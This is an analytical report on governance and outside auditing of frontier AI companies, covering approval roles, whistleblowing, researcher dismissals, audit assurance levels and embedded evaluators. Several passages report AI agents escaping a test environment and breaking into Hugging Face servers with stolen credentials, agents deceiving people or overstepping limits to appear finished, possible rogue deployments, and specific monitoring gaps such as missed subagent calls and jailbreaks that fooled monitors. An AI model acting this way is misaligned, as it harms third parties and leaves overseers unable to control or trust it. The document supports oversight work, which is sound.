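Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* establishes a Responsible Scaling Officer, a role close to that of a chief risk officer. The officer approves relevant decisions on developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, and checks whether the work has enough resources. The officer and the chief executive jointly make the final decision on whether the company has assessed its risks adequately and what it does next. The approval procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them like the one in the fictional company.

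The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive Anthropic's risk report after the two executives have approved it. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint a growing share of its board. Both bodies must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar dangers. The extra check is sensible because every developer can make that argument about the others. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers.

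At least 200 employees see the report without redactions, so many people could criticise a weak argument. The outside reviewers check only procedure each year, so they could find that a release lacked the officer's approval, but they wouldn't assess whether an approval was wise.

The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) confirms that the leadership has this power, which may be greater than "override" suggests because the group only makes recommendations. "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person appoints the group's members and chair, and can also make decisions without the group, which has no power to "filibuster".

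The board can reverse the leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. But the appendix doesn't require the leadership to refer a case to the committee after rejecting the group's advice, so the directors would have to ask or learn of the dispute some other way. Requiring the leadership to send them every rejected recommendation would take little effort.

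These arrangements were still current in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements, and described the older framework as the foundation of its approach. The newer document makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing risk for EU purposes, and refers readers to Appendix B for more detail on release decisions.

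The Future of Life Institute also finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the company's executives. Under the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which the institute quotes, a release goes ahead after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. That phrase could mean a committee or a single executive. An earlier version named councils that might approve plans for dealing with a dangerous model. Google may have a clear internal rule, but outsiders can't hold anyone to it without seeing it.

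Meta's framework is clearer about who decides, but it concentrates power in one role. The Chief AI Officer approves releases, oversees model evaluation and risk reduction, and supervises the Director of Alignment and Risk, who carries out that work. A director who wanted to block a model would have to persuade their own boss, and the framework doesn't mention a route to the board.

xAI's framework, from August 2025, assigns "risk owners" to deal with particular risks but doesn't state who makes the decision to release. It also allows that a model's expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a test identifies. That can be true, but without a named decision-maker nobody has to defend the judgement.

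### Speaking up

Employees whose concerns aren't heard through these channels may use a whistleblowing policy, which sets out how to report a problem and how the company will protect those who do. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies, while Google and Meta had given details of theirs to the Future of Life Institute in a survey. The institute scored the policies out of 10 on many features. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged between 5.4 and 5.7, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. Features with no available information scored zero, so a low score can reflect secrecy as well as a poor policy.

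The three leaders have different strengths. Of the five companies, only Anthropic got credit for letting investigators exchange messages with people who report anonymously. Only OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging a report within seven days and giving feedback within three months. None got any credit for checking, for at least a year after an investigation, whether the person who reported the problem had suffered for it, or for tracking retaliation, appeals and satisfaction among people who use the reporting system. Without such figures, a board can't tell whether staff make few reports because they have few concerns or because they don't trust the system.

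Complaints about senior people need a separate route. The Future of Life Institute scored Anthropic zero on this, which seems harsh, because Anthropic sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. But the guarantee covers only that officer. The board also gets updates on reports that the company may have broken its own policy, though these come quarterly and could arrive too late to affect a release.

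Anthropic also promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Any non-disparagement clause it does use must let them raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists. Under these terms, the fictional risk officer could have explained the resignation. In 2024, OpenAI faced public disputes over non-disparagement terms and over clauses that let it take back departing employees' shares.

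Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. The company obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. The dispute isn't about AI safety, but Meta's AI staff can presumably infer that the company might enforce similar agreements against them.

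### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), the company brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

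OpenAI said an investigation found that the people it dismissed had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of the alleged violations.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in their letter that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

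Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch, lists the letter's recipients as the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. The letter warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

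Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. To judge between the accounts, an investigator would need the wording of the rule, the messages to METR and a record of how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. The board's committee is better placed to ask for these than anyone outside the company.

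The letter's concern about fear among staff holds whichever account is right. If the researchers did overstep, their colleagues need to know what is off limits, or the cautious ones will stop talking to evaluators at all. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given OpenAI's whistleblowing policy zero for protecting reports of AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, while Anthropic and Google got full marks. Such protection might not have covered Korbak, who described the contact as ordinary work. For such work, a company could agree in writing what staff may share with each evaluator, and have independent directors review any dismissal over that sharing.

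### Leaving

Other safety staff left by choice that autumn. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. Digital Market Reports quoted him calling the company's culture "broken", and reported OpenAI's reply that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

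Whether this is good advice depends partly on what staff can achieve by staying. An employee who resigns publicly can alert outsiders to a problem they would never learn about from internal reports, unless a contract forbids the employee to explain it. But the company also loses someone who might have objected to the next release, and it chooses the successor. Employees give up much more influence by leaving if their objections reach independent directors than if those objections stop with the executive who wants the release.

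## What should an outside audit of an AI company examine?

Independent directors can act on an employee's warning only if they can find out whether it is true. An outside audit is one way to find out, but most outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers has been model testing, which is narrower than an audit.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) reduces a safety test of a model to whether the model did the right thing when given a particular input. For example, testers might send a model 500 requests for help with a cyberattack and count how many it refuses. An audit instead starts from something the company has stated or promised, or from a standard it should meet. If the company promises not to release a model until two named executives have read the test results, an auditor looks for the signed record, checks the dates, and asks the testers whether the executives saw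 the whole report. The auditor may also rerun some of the tests, partly to find out whether the company reported the results honestly.

The difference matters most when the danger arises before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing, so no test of the finished model could have caught the problem. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Auditors can't learn how a company responds to alarming behaviour by questioning its chatbot.

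### The whole company

The fullest plan for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage, who runs the research institute AVERI, published with 47 co-authors in January 2026. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. Several co-authors work for organisations that could expect to carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so the plan is partly a case for their own services.

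It has eight principles: cover four kinds of risk, examine the whole company, state how much confidence each audit gives, get deep but secure access, keep findings up to date, use independent experts, follow a rigorous method, and report clearly.

The four kinds of risk are deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, including an AI system escaping human control; theft of or tampering with models and data; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. The plan leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents, and found that the categories covered every entry that involved both frontier AI and serious harm. The comparison is a useful check on whether the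 categories cover everyday harms, but no such database can include an existential catastrophe.

Auditors should examine the company as a whole because they can be right about one part of it and wrong about the danger it poses. The paper calls this an "abstraction error" and describes four ways to make one:

- The company's best-known chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use a more capable research model with wider permissions.
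- The model may stay the same while the software around it changes. Connecting it to a new tool or loosening a filter can make it more dangerous a week after the audit.
- Safe parts can add up to something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out in pieces when a program chains many steps together.
- The public product may have strong protections while the model's weights sit on a poorly guarded server, where a thief could copy them.

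Auditors would examine a company's models and the software around them, its governance, and its computing hardware. They would inspect the hardware because even a secret training run uses processors. A company that can't account for its computing power may not know what its staff are doing, or may be hiding something.

### Access, expiry and reports

At a minimum, auditors need extensive access to the model's API, the interface through which other programs send it requests. For stronger conclusions, they also need versions without safeguards, to see the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. They would read incident reports, meeting notes and records of decisions, and interview staff about anything the documents don't cover. The company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then train its next model to pass them. If it refuses access without a good reason, the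 auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

AI products change so often that an audit finding can become misleading within days. Under the plan, each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and would lapse or be downgraded if any of them changed materially. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, and use software to monitor settings that change daily. They would also look again after each major training run, release or incident.

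Aviation has a similar rule. An organisation must seek an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that there is no agreement on which changes to an AI system should cancel an audit finding. If a small adjustment to a filter does, a developer could spend most of the year without a valid audit. If only a new model does, auditors will miss the second kind of abstraction error.

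Under the rules on method, auditors would write down what counts as a failure before seeing any results, and keep records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the work. They would choose their own methods and could widen the inquiry if something looked wrong. The company could correct factual errors in the draft and have its objections recorded, but it could not rewrite the conclusions.

The final report would state what the auditors examined, what they left out and why, how confident they are, their reasoning, and what the company should fix. The board and relevant executives would receive the full report, which would make it harder for bad news to get held up below them, as it did before Challenger's launch. The public might get only a summary from the company, with a statement from the auditors that the summary is fair.

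### Four levels of assurance

The plan grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from 1 to 4, because a three-week visit can't support the same conclusions as three years of continuous access.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| What auditors see | One system through its API, with safety filters on and off; an outline of safeguards; an organisation chart; a few key staff | Several systems, including some of their inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff from many departments | Every model in full; any process or decision; detailed records of computing power | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, evidence from the hardware and surprise inspections |
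| What they take on trust | Most of what the company states | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving them | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat |
| What they can conclude | They found no glaring problem with one system | The company followed its stated practice in the areas they examined | The company's account of its major activities is very likely true | The claim holds even if the company tries hard to cheat |
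| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

*Frontier AI Auditing* calls AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI. AAL-2 is its near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and in January 2026 the paper expected that level to become achievable by the middle of the year. It judged AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but said that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and the paper suggests it might one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

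The main dividing line is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they would probably miss a determined fraud. The levels measure how confident the auditors are in their findings, not how safe the company is, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with great confidence that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Many people will probably misread "AAL-3" as a high safety rating, much as the public tends to believe that a financial audit rules out fraud when auditors promise far less.

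The cost estimates come with "very high uncertainty" and may be too low. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in by having AI systems analyse the agents' records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that this analysis alone cost about $400,000, which is within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit.

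### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring covers every internal deployment. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, often before public release, for instance as an agent that writes code or runs experiments. The monitors are usually other AI models that review what the agents do and flag anything suspicious.

At AAL-1, the auditors would read an outline of the monitoring, interview the person who runs it and obtain a written statement that the claim is true. They might notice that the company exempts some kinds of work. But an AAL-1 audit covers only one system, so they could at most report that they had found nothing to contradict a claim about every system.

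At AAL-2, the auditors would test the monitoring themselves. They could pick 500 agent sessions at random from the company's logs and look for each one in the monitors' records. If the monitors missed 1% of sessions, the sample would have a 99% chance of including at least one missed session. If the monitors missed 0.1%, the chance would be only 39% (1 − 0.999^500), and the auditors would need about 3,000 sessions to raise it to 95%. They could also start harmless test agents in different parts of the company and check whether the monitors detected them.

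Checks like these find gaps. Charnock and colleagues report that METR tested some of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026 and found that the monitors didn't cover agents working outside Claude Code, the company's coding tool. They also missed every call to a "subagent", a helper that an agent starts to do part of its task. Changing a single setting could disguise where an agent's work came from and make a monitor much less likely to read it. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's systems.

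An auditor should sample the most dangerous activities separately, however small their share of the total, because gaps in monitoring are not random and a random sample can miss them. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic, yet the monitors that read its agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

AAL-2 auditors also depend on the company's list of sessions. If a team runs agents on machines that are missing from the list, auditors who sample from it will not find those agents. At AAL-3, the auditors would compare the list with the company's use of computing power. If the company's processors did 10 million hours of work in a month and the listed jobs used 9.6 million, the company must account for the other 400,000. The auditors could then conclude that the monitoring covers every deployment above an agreed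 size, though they might still miss a smaller one.

The company could also have falsified its records of computing power. To rule this out, AAL-4 auditors would take evidence directly from the processors, arrive unannounced, and offer rewards to staff who reveal hidden machines. They could then vouch for the claim to someone who assumes the company would lie.

Even if the coverage claim is true, it might reassure people more than it should, because a monitor can read everything an agent does and still not recognise an attack. METR found that basic jailbreaks (inputs written to get round a model's rules) reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors. An auditor who only confirmed coverage would miss the more important question of whether the monitors catch attacks.

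### Two designs for embedded evaluation

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing access inside a developer, close to what an employee has. In September 2026, just after the heads of several frontier AI companies endorsed the idea, two groups published advice on how to do it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds the work around a developer's safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. It is concerned with scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developers in pursuit of goals they did not intend. A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence:

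1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
3. The model never attempted it during internal deployment.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone or something would notice.

Testing the finished model mainly helps evaluators assess the second claim. To assess the first, they need to see how the company trained the model. Apollo Research has proposed "training-run assessments", in which outsiders examine earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

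This design is attractive because a developer has to commit to definite claims that one solid counterexample can disprove. The drawback is that a claim containing "never" is much easier to disprove than to prove. If evaluators find no attempted subversion, the third claim may be true, or they may have missed the attempt, so the third claim needs the fourth beside it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a later post that applies the design to AI monitors, similarly separates the claim that monitors cover all internal deployment from the claims that they would detect a rogue agent and that they can themselves be trusted.

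The choice of claims also affects what an auditor examines. A developer free to write its own claims would choose ones it could defend, so it helps that Apollo specifies them. But an evaluator testing Apollo's four claims wouldn't find out whether a foreign state could steal the model's weights.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, is about the terms on which evaluators work. It sets five conditions:

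1. Evaluators are independent. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, their pay doesn't depend on what they find, and they control what they write.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them reveal where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the board without a filter. The company can redact only for narrow reasons, such as privacy and security, and within a time limit.
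4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unflattering.
5. They get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

A company needs both kinds of advice. Evaluators could meet all five conditions and still spend months on a trivial question, or they could test the right claim under a contract that forbids them to publish the answer. Apollo Research acknowledges that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its November 2026 pilot with OpenAI, in which it secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work. The letter gives evaluators a route to the board but no power to delay a release,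 so the board would still have to act on troubling findings.

### Who pays, and who is qualified?

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that embarrasses it. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. A common rule of thumb in finance is that a client threatens an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An audit firm that worked only for frontier AI developers, and earned the same from each, would need at least seven clients to keep each one's share below 15%, and at least 11 to keep it below 10%. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that AI may need a higher limit, and suggests that audit firms could also take on other kinds of client.

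Product testing is a more encouraging precedent. Companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify their goods because some buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. A laboratory that certified products too easily would destroy the trust that makes its mark worth paying for. Insurers and large customers could put similar pressure on AI auditors. But buyers can discover that a certified product is faulty by using it, while a lenient audit of catastrophic risks might go unnoticed until a catastrophe happened.

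The plan's safeguards include waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, public registers of financial ties, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. Apollo Research already keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of its evaluations of that company. These rules address individuals' conflicts of interest, but an auditing organisation may still depend on the company for its next contract. The best remedy is for someone other than the audited company to pay, perhaps through a common fund. The plan requires this only from AAL-3, so a company could go on paying its own auditors at both of the levels the plan describes as achievable soon. The plan also calls for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors.

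Qualified auditors are also scarce. They need expertise in AI testing, computer security and governance, and sometimes in biological weapons. Many of the people who know the technology best own shares in the companies that built it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that embedded work may require evaluators to take staff away from research and pre-release testing, so it could make the shortage worse at first.

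Brundage and colleagues answer that one lead auditor can take responsibility for the whole audit and subcontract the specialised parts, and that academics could train to do some of the work. Former employees of a developer could help with narrow technical questions without leading the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be accredited, with separate endorsements for fields such as biosecurity. The threat of lawsuits also deters auditors, since a developer whose share price fell after a bad report could sue a small audit firm and ruin it. The paper suggests legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but not so much that nobody is liable when an audit misses something.

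### Keeping secrets

Developers reasonably worry that auditors will leak valuable information to rivals or thieves. An auditor working on site may overhear plans unrelated to the audit. Remote access is also risky, because the company has to send credentials over the internet, and a thief who obtains them may gain more access than the auditor could. Charnock and colleagues therefore argue that on-site work can be safer if auditors use the company's computers in a locked room and the company screens whatever they take away.

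Banking regulators have faced the same problem. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI auditors could also cover the developer's competitors. With strict enough terms, an auditor might pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a rival the week after leaving.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. After a data breach at Capital One, a US court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. A developer could fear that an honest audit would supply evidence against it while rivals that refused an audit stayed safe. Charnock and colleagues mostly reply that developers will have to accept this risk, since an audit that can't uncover anything embarrassing is worthless. But they also mention exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the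 evaluators publish. Such clauses seem a mistake, because the companies with the worst findings would have the most reason to use them.

### What standard should a company meet?

Auditors of frontier AI developers have no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use. The laws that apply to these developers mostly require them to have safety policies, without specifying much of what the policies must contain. An auditor can check a developer against its own safety framework, but a company that promises less will pass more easily.

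Two general standards can guide part of an audit. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2023, is voluntary and divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for the system a company uses to manage AI, and independent bodies can certify that the company meets them. An auditor could use either one to check whether a developer has assigned responsibility for each risk, keeps proper records and corrects problems it finds.

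Both are meant for any organisation that develops or uses AI, including hospitals and banks. Neither specifies which capabilities are too dangerous to release, which tests would reveal them, or how well a frontier model's weights should be protected. NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so a developer could follow it carefully, document every step, and still accept an enormous risk.

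Other documents deal only with evaluation. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), points to another NIST document, 800-2, for good practice in disclosing results. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard covers evaluators' independence, their access and what they may publish. These documents would help a reader decide whether to trust an audit, but they don't set out what a developer must do to pass one.

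Developers may write some of the audit standards themselves. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a CNN report that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. These companies know the technology, but they would be setting the standard for their own products. *Frontier AI Auditing* prefers a body like the one the United States created to inspect financial auditors after Enron. The new body would need government approval for its standards, could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and would have many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

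A precise standard risks box-ticking again, since companies will aim at whatever the auditors measure, but a vague one lets them shop around for a lenient auditor. One proposal is to keep the goals fixed and let the methods change as AI does. It also borrows from penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its computers. The testers can look for weaknesses that nobody has listed and combine several small ones into a serious attack.

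The most practical safeguard in the plan is to have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. If the first auditor found no gaps in a developer's monitoring and the second finds that the monitoring misses every subagent, the oversight body has evidence about the first auditor's reliability as well as the developer's monitoring.

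## How much access have companies given to outside evaluators?

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly saw a nearly finished model for a short time before the company released it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms OpenAI offered at the time. Evaluators received early versions of a model, some with fewer safeguards, and several could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's sample contract required them to get the company's written approval before publishing anything. The contract also treated the output of unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator that saw something alarming in a model OpenAI never released would have needed the company's permission to tell anyone.

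Sometimes outsiders examined methods as well. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal could do with the models. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the experiment, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. But this review still concerned a model that OpenAI planned to release to the public.

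Apollo Research argues that severe dangers can arise well before release, while a company is using a model internally. A misaligned model might start unsupervised copies of itself or try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing. Evaluators also worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use.

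### METR's first look inside

METR had tried a broader approach a few months before the break-in. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving.

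METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it going. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- Means: agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
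- Motive: on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the job or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which agents had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.
- Opportunity: the companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and people could disable or fool them.

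The evidence on opportunity includes METR's test of Anthropic's internal monitors. A researcher posed as a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. An AI agent plans in its chain of thought, which monitors can read, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors in the same way.

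Overall, METR thought that internal agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

This reassurance depends partly on information METR had to take on trust. Reading a model's reasoning is a good safeguard only if the reasoning is honest, and METR's evidence for this included the companies' own statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

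The terms were also generous to the companies. Any of them could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies had no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact what they had shared, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It disclosed all this and wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

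### Checking Anthropic's reasoning

METR has also reviewed reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks from its own models. For the earliest review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both redacted drafts and unredacted ones that the public does not see, and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on the danger that AI might speed up AI research faster than anyone could manage. In its May review, METR (2026) judged that this section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR thought the results were weak evidence of the overall risk because of the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied more evidence,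 including an internal review of the report, the list of survey questions and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

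The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it didn't show how close the estimate was to 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that testing through a chat window could not have produced.

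### The September pledges

The Hugging Face break-in made access a public issue. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every frontier AI company give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to providing this access whether or not other companies did. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access.

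Both companies also made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) summarises the relevant commitment as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge in those words is much looser than what Amodei and Altman had promised, since a company could keep it by showing an auditor one model for two weeks.

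The government has left the details to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that the White House favoured letting the industry police itself, and quotes an official who complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything". In the same week, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme for reporting incidents, with outside auditors for the more complex ones.

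Google and Meta contributed internal models to the Frontier Risk Report, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have given METR access. CGTN (2026) reports that in May the US government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate new models before release. Those agreements predate the September pledges and concern the older kind of test. In September, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

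### What the agreements allow

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators from METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of virology, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face, whose head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

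OpenAI followed a month later. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal computations. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the pilot's terms. The table compares four of the arrangements.

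| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, with broad use of internal tools | Red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
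| Team and duration | Six people; Anthropic pledged ongoing access | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | Anthropic pays | OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer payment, which some evaluators declined | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Right to publish | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | No standard yet for how evaluators report | Two public reports | A public report under Transluce's editorial control |
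| Power to withhold | Anthropic can require some redactions | No standard yet for what evaluators may see | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It will choose its own priorities within that run, and has also agreed in principle to assess OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit the company's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. The work is probably useful, but an outside audit is meant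 to inform people other than the company's engineers.

OpenAI's new terms are a real improvement on its contracts of a year earlier, when every publication needed its approval. Apollo and Transluce can now report that OpenAI withheld something and explain how this limited their conclusions. Transluce will also list what it asked to see and which requests OpenAI refused. If Transluce and OpenAI's staff can't settle a dispute over access or redactions, Transluce can take it directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the unredacted findings.

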